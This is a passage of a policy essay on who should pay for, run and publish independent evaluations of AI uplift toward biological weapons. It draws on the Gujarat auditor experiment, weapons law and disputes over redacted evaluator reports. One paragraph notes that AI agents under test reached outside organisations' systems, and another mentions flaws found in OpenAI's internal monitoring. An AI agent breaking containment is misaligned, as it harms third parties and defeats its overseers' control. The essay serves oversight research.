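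These rules don't remove the main incentive. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor on a fixed fee may still expect a favourable finding to bring more work or continued access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that this incentive changes findings comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

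- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. The other plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

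The higher fee mattered because a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Under the old rules, many auditors probably never took all the readings they reported.

Auditors under the old rules tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. The repeat visits showed that 29% of their readings falsely put a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. They generally reported more pollution at plants where the pool paid them, although this comparison is less precise.

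About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, a modest reduction relative to how widely readings vary. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly.

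The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much the central pool achieved by itself. They doubt that some parts would work alone, since a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one whoever paid the fee. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect, but they had not randomised the timing.

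### What carries over to AI trials

The experiment shows that an auditor's honesty can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. Research groups have scientific reputations to protect and publish their methods, so the effect may be smaller among them than among Gujarat's auditors. But a similar pattern appears in credit ratings, a more closely watched market. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

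By offering too little money, a payer can bias the findings without altering any data. Cheap audits in Gujarat often had missing measurements. Similarly, a cheap capability trial has too few volunteers, so it will usually find no significant uplift, which suits the developer.

Other parts of the arrangement would be harder to copy. Gujarat's rules fixed which pollutants an auditor had to measure, whereas the designers of a capability trial choose the task, the volunteers and the definition of success. A developer could get a reassuring result from honest researchers by commissioning a trial too hard for any novice to finish. Paying from a pool would not prevent this unless someone other than the developer also decided what the trial tested.

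Laboratory trials are also harder to check than the Gujarat audits. Half the repeat visits in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit, and each auditor produced so many readings that a sample was enough to reveal the auditor's habits. A laboratory group that runs two trials a year produces only two main results. Repeating one trial in five would cost an average of $760,000 a year and leave most results unchecked. It would be more practical for a second team to rescore a random fifth of the volunteers' samples and records in every trial. That would catch careless or dishonest scoring, but not a badly chosen task.

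Random assignment also requires several testers who can do the same job. In Gujarat, 42 auditing firms were working in the experiment's first year, but so far only Active Site has published a laboratory trial with more than 100 novices. A fund for AI trials would have to pay to train new teams before it could choose among them at random.

The plants cleaned up because a bad reading could lead to a penalty. A developer faces no comparable penalty when a trial finds uplift, so more honest findings might not change its behaviour.

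### Funds, levies, public budgets and donations

The ways of paying differ mainly in how much control they leave with the developer.

| Way of paying | Who collects the money | Who picks the tester | Who can stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the tester | Nobody, as the developer pays directly | The developer | The developer |
| Developers' common fund | An industry body or a trust | The fund's managers | The contributors, unless they have paid in advance |
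| Compulsory levy | An administrator set up by law | The administrator's committee | Legislators, or the body that approves the budget |
| Public budget | The government, through taxes | A government institute | Legislators or ministers |
| Philanthropy | A foundation | The foundation | The foundation, usually when a grant ends |

The contributors to a common fund can steer it without altering any result. They can pay for novice trials but not expert ones, or stop funding trials after a round with alarming results. They could also influence publication. For the Active Site trial, the Forum announced that an independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would first review the results, and that this review would determine whether and when they were published. Someone should check biology papers for dangerous details, but a fund's contributors should have no say in choosing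 the reviewers.

Contributors can give up some control by paying in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts. It set up an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends one. At Active Site's cost per volunteer, the same sum would pay for two trials a year with about 870 people in each. However, Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further money, so a company that disliked a trial's results could wait for the trust to run down.

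A fund can also bring in contributors with different interests. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly finance the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Two committees assess its projects, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Sentinel Bio, a charity devoted to preventing pandemics, has little reason to play down a biological risk, so it may have provided a similar balance in the Active Site trial.

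Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy, which companies would pay in advance on a sliding scale. One body would decide which testers were qualified, a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, and a committee would assign the work. Testers would bid by submitting a plan, and the committee would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. A company could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it could not choose a more lenient one.

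The administrator would pay the tester for completing agreed stages, without needing to see the findings. The tester would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original tester could veto its use. The reserve could pay for checks like those the engineering colleges carried out in Gujarat.

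Most precedents for this plan are only partial. American companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the board oversees auditors, whom the companies still hire themselves. Drug companies' fees pay officials to review trials that the companies have already run. Even in Gujarat, the pool held money raised for the research, so the experiment showed the effect of plants losing control of the audit, but not of having to pay into a fund.

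The closest precedent is in British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent review of a firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. A government could do the same with AI trials by choosing the tester, setting the dates and charging the developers. This would still need a law, but not a new fund. Illinois has gone only part of the way, because its law requires large developers to undergo audits but lets them hire the auditors.

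A levy would shift the companies' pressure to whoever sets the fees. Companies could lobby for low fees, and an underfunded trial would probably find nothing. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget, which would make it harder to cut quietly. For a continuing trial, the law should also set a minimum number of volunteers per round, so that a smaller budget couldn't produce a weaker trial under the same name.

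Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants accurate findings. That may work for ordinary failures of AI products, but an engineered pandemic could cost more than any insurer could cover, and insurers would probably exclude it from their policies. There is so little evidence that Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one funding model, though they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

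Public budgets keep developers out of all these decisions, and the cost is small for a government. Two trials a year at Active Site's cost would take about 4% of UK AISI's budget, though 38% of CAISI's. The usual objection, that taxpayers shouldn't pay to measure a risk that companies create and profit from, is a good argument for recovering the money later but a poor reason to delay a trial this cheap. The stronger objection is that governments change their minds. A new minister can cut the budget, and a public body can stop publishing even while it keeps its funding, as CAISI's long silence about its findings shows.

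Foundations can start paying for trials sooner because they don't need a new law or agreement among rival companies. But a foundation has no duty to renew a grant, and its priorities affect which trials are run. A foundation that works on pandemics is unlikely to pay for robot trials, and it may prefer biology trials that seem likely to find danger. Donors can also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their own financial ties, and evaluators funded by donations should also disclose their donors' ties.

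A combination of public money and foundation grants, under a contract that covers several rounds, is probably the best immediate way to fund a laboratory trial with novices. Developers could contribute if they paid in advance and had no say over the tester, the task or publication.

### Evaluators who refuse payment

METR took no payment for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and it planned to use its own funds for its embedded work at Anthropic. This removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs developers to give it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. For a laboratory trial, access to a model without safeguards may matter more than a fee, because another donor can replace the fee but only the developer can supply the model.

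Public bodies can be in the same position. If Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab came to rely on the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, the companies would have leverage over it that its budget would not show.

In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. About 30% of the plants in the study still submitted none in a given year, though some may not have been eligible. An AI developer that turns away an evaluator usually risks only criticism. Changing who pays will therefore achieve little unless developers must also commit to giving evaluators access before they know the results.

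### A comparison that could settle the matter

Existing trials can't show whether payment biases findings about AI, because trials with different funders also used different tasks, volunteers and models. For example, Anthropic's own trials found much more uplift than Active Site's, but they tested written plans instead of laboratory work, so the difference doesn't show whether funding affected the results.

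A better test would copy the Gujarat experiment. Whenever a developer wanted an outside evaluation, a coin toss would decide whether the developer or an independent fund chose and paid the tester. A second team, unaware of who had done so, would then spend longer testing the same version of the model. Researchers would count how often the first tester had wrongly reported that a dangerous ability was absent.

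If the error rates were 29% and 6%, roughly as in Gujarat, the formula used for the biology trials gives about 39 evaluations in each group, or 78 in total. If the fund reduced errors by only half as much, the experiment would need about 210 in each group. A total of 78 is realistic for tests on computers, since CAISI alone had completed more than 40 by May 2026. It is unrealistic for laboratory trials, because 78 of them would cost about $148 million, not counting repeats.

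For laboratory trials, researchers could instead study the design stage, where a tester has the most freedom. They could ask 80 teams with experience of medical trials to submit a plan and budget for measuring the same kind of uplift. They would tell half the teams that a developer would choose the winner, and the other half that an independent fund would. Reviewers who did not know which group a plan came from would calculate its chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point rise. Both contracts would have to be real and offer the prospect of repeat work, because the study would test whether the hope of keeping a client influences the design.

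If the plans written for the developer were clearly weaker, governments would have a strong reason to stop developers from choosing their own testers. If the plans were equally good, a developer could reasonably pay for a trial itself, as long as the team registered its plan in advance and outsiders scored the results.

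## What law and secrecy allow each body to test and publish

Lawful trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons use stand-ins, such as a harmless virus, a written plan or the defence of a crop. Asking volunteers to make a real weapon would be the most realistic test, but it would be a crime, and a government that ordered it would be breaking a treaty.

### What the weapons laws forbid

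The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars more than 180 countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The ban on agents depends on purpose and quantity, not on a list of organisms. A government laboratory can therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could hardly justify fifty kilograms.

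Protective purposes can include finding out what an attacker could do. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on several secret American projects of this kind. In one, called Bacchus, a Defense Department team tested whether terrorists could build a germ factory from commercially available equipment. The team built a small one and produced harmless bacteria in it, which was close to a capability trial without the AI. In another, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered this work defensive too, but some arms control specialists thought it broke the convention, because the ban on delivery equipment makes no exception for protective purposes.

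The convention also requires each country to outlaw the same conduct by people on its territory. In the United States, anyone who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Anyone who possesses a type or quantity of agent that no protective, research or other peaceful purpose reasonably justifies can go to prison for up to ten years. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 contains a similar ban, with a maximum sentence of life.

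Since these laws depend on purpose, a tester should be able to prove its own, because outsiders often cannot tell what it is. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that when Anthropic disclosed the suspicious uses of Claude that it had blocked, it acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine. A trial team that registers its aim, materials and methods before it starts has good evidence of a peaceful purpose.

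### Rules on pathogens and volunteers

The United States lists especially dangerous pathogens and toxins as "select agents". To hold one, a laboratory must generally register with the federal government, accept inspections and have its staff checked by the FBI. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a trial team could not avoid them by starting from DNA or RNA instead of the virus.

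Other rules protect the volunteers. Under the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with people, an ethics board must approve most studies that the federal government funds or runs. The board weighs risks to participants but is not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. It could therefore approve a trial as safe for the volunteers without considering whether the published transcripts would help an attacker. Someone else has to consider that risk, as the advisory board for Active Site's trial did.

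| Rule | Who must follow it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments, including their laboratories | Protective and other peaceful work |
| US law on biological weapons | Everyone | Protective work, genuine research and other peaceful uses |
| US select agent rules | Anyone holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Work with listed agents after registration, and with unlisted ones without it |
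| Common Rule | Federal agencies and the researchers they fund | Most privately funded trials |
| National Institutes of Health guidelines on genetic engineering | Institutions that receive the agency's money for such work | Other laboratories, which may follow the guidelines voluntarily |

A company that pays for a trial in which novices work with harmless materials needs few formal permissions. It may not need approval from an ethics board, although university partners and scientific journals usually require it. A university can run the same trial but generally has to get approval from its own committees first. Review is less of a burden for a series than for a single experiment, because the committees already know the design by the second round.

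The law lets a state laboratory test the most. If the laboratory is registered, its trained staff may work with a listed pathogen for a genuine defensive purpose, which might suit a trial with experts. No sensible laboratory would let novices handle one. But the Biological Weapons Convention binds governments directly and has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to declare their defence programmes every year, but many do not. Other countries could easily mistake a government's secret trial of weapons-related skills for a weapons programme, so governments, unlike companies, have this reason to publish their trials.

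### What the stand-ins leave out

Growing a harmless virus can require many of the same skills as growing a dangerous one, but the volunteers who do it don't have to obtain a forbidden pathogen, hide what they are doing or avoid infecting themselves. So their success rate in a well-equipped laboratory is probably higher than that of people trying to grow a dangerous virus would be.

Stand-ins can also exaggerate the help that a public model gives. With its safeguards on, a model may answer a question about a harmless virus but refuse the same question about a dangerous one, so a trial that uses the harmless virus measures help that an attacker would not get. Testers can measure the model's helpfulness and its refusals separately, by running the practical trial on a model without safeguards and checking on a computer how often the public version refuses.

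Splitting the work into separate exercises makes testing safer, but researchers cannot simply multiply the success rates to find how many people could do all of it. In Active Site's trial, 55%, 18% and 12% of the volunteers without AI completed the three core tasks. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, about 1.2% would have completed all three. In fact 6.6% did, because capable people tended to succeed repeatedly. For the group with AI, multiplying gives 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three. Multiplying therefore makes AI look helpful, although a slightly smaller share of people finished with it than without it. So few people finished that luck could explain this reversal, but a trial that gave each task to different volunteers would have had only the multiplied figures.

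Tests that ask only for written plans involve no pathogens. American law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends violence or knows that the pupil does, so it does not apply to honest testers. British law is stricter about documents. It is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, and the law lists academic research as one. A university would therefore have clearer protection than a private evaluator, which might want UK AISI to commission the work.

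Someone also has to judge how closely a stand-in matches the real task. A detailed public comparison could help an attacker learn what the real task involves, so a government laboratory with cleared staff is well suited to this work. It could, for example, publish whether the stand-in is easier than the real task, about as hard, or harder, and keep its reasons secret.

### Who may hold a model without safeguards

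A laboratory needs government approval to hold a listed virus, but the United States appears to have no comparable register for AI models without safeguards. The developer decides who may use such a model and sets the conditions by contract. Charnock and colleagues cite tests of these models by METR and SecureBio, and CAISI also receives such models. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards themselves.

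The security of models that developers keep private depends a good deal on the tester's habits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

A laboratory trial can copy part of this. The volunteers need to use the model, but they don't need to know which company made it or whether it is on sale. The people who score their samples don't need access to the model. The developer should still expect some volunteers to talk, so the trial should not depend on their silence.

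### Who answers for harm

A volunteer hurt by careless supervision could sue the organisation running the trial under ordinary negligence law. The Common Rule forbids consent forms that make people give up this right. For studies with more than minimal risk, it also requires researchers to tell volunteers whether they will provide compensation or treatment for injuries, but it doesn't oblige them to provide either. A funder that wants volunteers back every six months should pay for insurance that covers compensation and treatment.

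The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, with several exceptions, but generally not for the negligence of its contractors. A private contractor runs Los Alamos, so a volunteer injured there would probably have to claim against the contractor first. The agreement for a trial should name the responsible party before anyone enters the laboratory.

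In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems belonging to outside organisations. A tester must therefore be able to contain an agent as well as measure it, and the tester's contract should settle who compensates outsiders if containment fails.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour", in which a developer promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within an agreed scope. The agreement would also preserve evaluators' right to report wrongdoing. The promise would stop a developer from using the threat of a lawsuit to soften a report. But it would cover only the developer's own claims, so an injured volunteer, a hacked company or a prosecutor could still take legal action.

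A small research group could not pay for the damage from a serious accident. The developer usually has much more money and also benefits from the test, so it should cover losses caused by the model unless the tester ignored the agreed precautions. Testers would then still have a reason to be careful, and small groups could afford to take part.

### The case for secret results

The American government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it generally cannot classify the results of a privately funded biology trial. A private team therefore mostly decides for itself what to withhold, unless it has signed a contract with a developer or used classified information. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because they can be secret from the moment somebody creates them.

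Defenders of secrecy worry first that a detailed report could help attackers by identifying which model gives the best advice, which step novices usually fail at and what helps them past it. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything related to its safety work partly because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and partly because of commercial sensitivity. The worry about attackers is reasonable for transcripts and for rankings of models at specific tasks. It is much weaker for totals, since an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that five of 76 people succeeded without AI and four of 77 with it.

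The other argument is that people speak more freely in private. A developer may show an evaluator an embarrassing failure only if it trusts the evaluator to be discreet. Charnock and colleagues note that a court can compel disclosure of documents such as board minutes once a company has shared them, which may make companies reluctant to share them. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction, according to The Indian Express.

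However, a body can publish its findings while keeping its sources confidential. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes, removes identifying details and publishes the reports. A laboratory trial also depends less on candour than a company inspection does, because most of the evidence comes from volunteers and their samples.

### The case for public evidence

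In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they cannot inspect. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. She now works at METR, which has itself had to withhold evidence, but she says the views are her own.

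In her 80,000 Hours interview, she also raises a practical objection to telling only a small agency. The agency might be too slow to interpret the evidence, and it cannot create common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something and knows that the others know it too. Suppose an institute privately tells a minister and three chief executives that a quarter of novices now finish a dangerous series of tasks. Each may be alarmed, but none can mention the result in Parliament or to shareholders, and a company that slows down cannot be sure its rivals have heard the same news. If the institute published the result, nobody could claim not to know about it.

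The point about speed is weaker in biology than in research on loss of control, because a few specialists can interpret a randomised trial fairly quickly if the team registered its main measure in advance. The point about common knowledge applies fully. No specialist can settle how much uplift society should accept, so legislators and the public need to see the figures.

Classified tests lack both advantages. The Federation of American Scientists points out, for example, that Executive Order 14409 gives no public definition of the "covered frontier models" that officials select. A company, a legislator and an outside scientist could each have a different idea of how much ability the term implies. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. A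 government could meet this modest request without releasing any results, but that would not satisfy Cotra.

### The argument over evaluators' reports

Developers and evaluators argued over these questions in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. One of the two people thought that Anthropic's position had begun to shift by 8 October.

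The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More than 200 researchers have now signed the September letter calling for independent control of findings.

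Later in October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. This limit on disclosure does more damage than the summary's brevity, because readers who don't know that text was removed may think the account is complete.

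Redactions can make an independent evaluator's conclusions harder for the public to check, as METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

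Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what had caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR.

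His argument about risk may be right, but Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons for the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which reason led it to remove which passage. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Still, Anthropic did not suppress METR's awkward conclusions, one of which was that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

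In biology, a similar report might state that uplift had doubled but omit the number of volunteers, the tasks and the success rates. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, so it would find it harder than METR to object. A safety check on a biology report is sensible, but a general right of approval could also let the company block a harmless but embarrassing finding.

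### Publishing part of the result

Four compromises would let a trial team publish something useful without releasing everything.

| Compromise | What outsiders receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The full report after a fixed wait | The danger may grow or spread in the meantime |
| Summary results | The conclusion and main figures | Outsiders cannot check how the team got them |
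| Published methods with withheld items | The design, scoring rules and scores, but not the sensitive tasks or answers | Outsiders cannot judge the missing items |
| Narrow redaction rights | A detailed report with limited cuts | The cuts may fall on the best evidence |

Delaying publication is useful when someone can fix the problem in the meantime. A developer could tighten a filter before the public learns that it is weak, but a delay does little good once people have downloaded the model's weights. The delay also needs a fixed end, or it can become permanent. With a limit of 90 days after the experiment, results for a model released just after a six-monthly round began would appear about 11 months after its release.

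Summaries are safer to publish, but they are often too short, like UK AISI's on novices in the laboratory. A summary should always include the number of people in each group, the number who succeeded, the statistical uncertainty, the versions of the models and the state of their safeguards, none of which would teach anybody how to make a weapon.

Withholding details from published research has proved difficult before. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two research groups to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials could not quickly set up a system for giving the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both that year. Details of capability trials are easier to withhold, because other teams can repeat the method with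 their own harmless tasks, without the original transcripts.

Redaction works best when the evaluator keeps control of the text and the company can remove only specified kinds of information. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to state whether each redaction is material to their conclusions. Each redaction should also be labelled with its reason, such as public safety or trade secrets. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but in a continuing trial it would let the company withhold the results of its worst rounds and leave a misleading trend.

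Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the evaluation record. The company and an oversight body would receive the full record, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymised findings combined from many evaluations. Everyone would get a statement of what the evaluators assessed, the overall result and its limitations. If the company disputed a technical finding, an independent panel would examine it, and unresolved disagreements would stay in the record.

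A team running a novice trial with harmless materials should publish nearly everything within 90 days and keep back only the transcripts and tasks that a biosecurity reviewer considers dangerous. A trial that uses classified information needs more secrecy, but the government could still publish the number of participants, the success rates and whether a second laboratory agreed with the interpretation. In either case, someone other than the developer should settle disputes over redactions before the next round begins.
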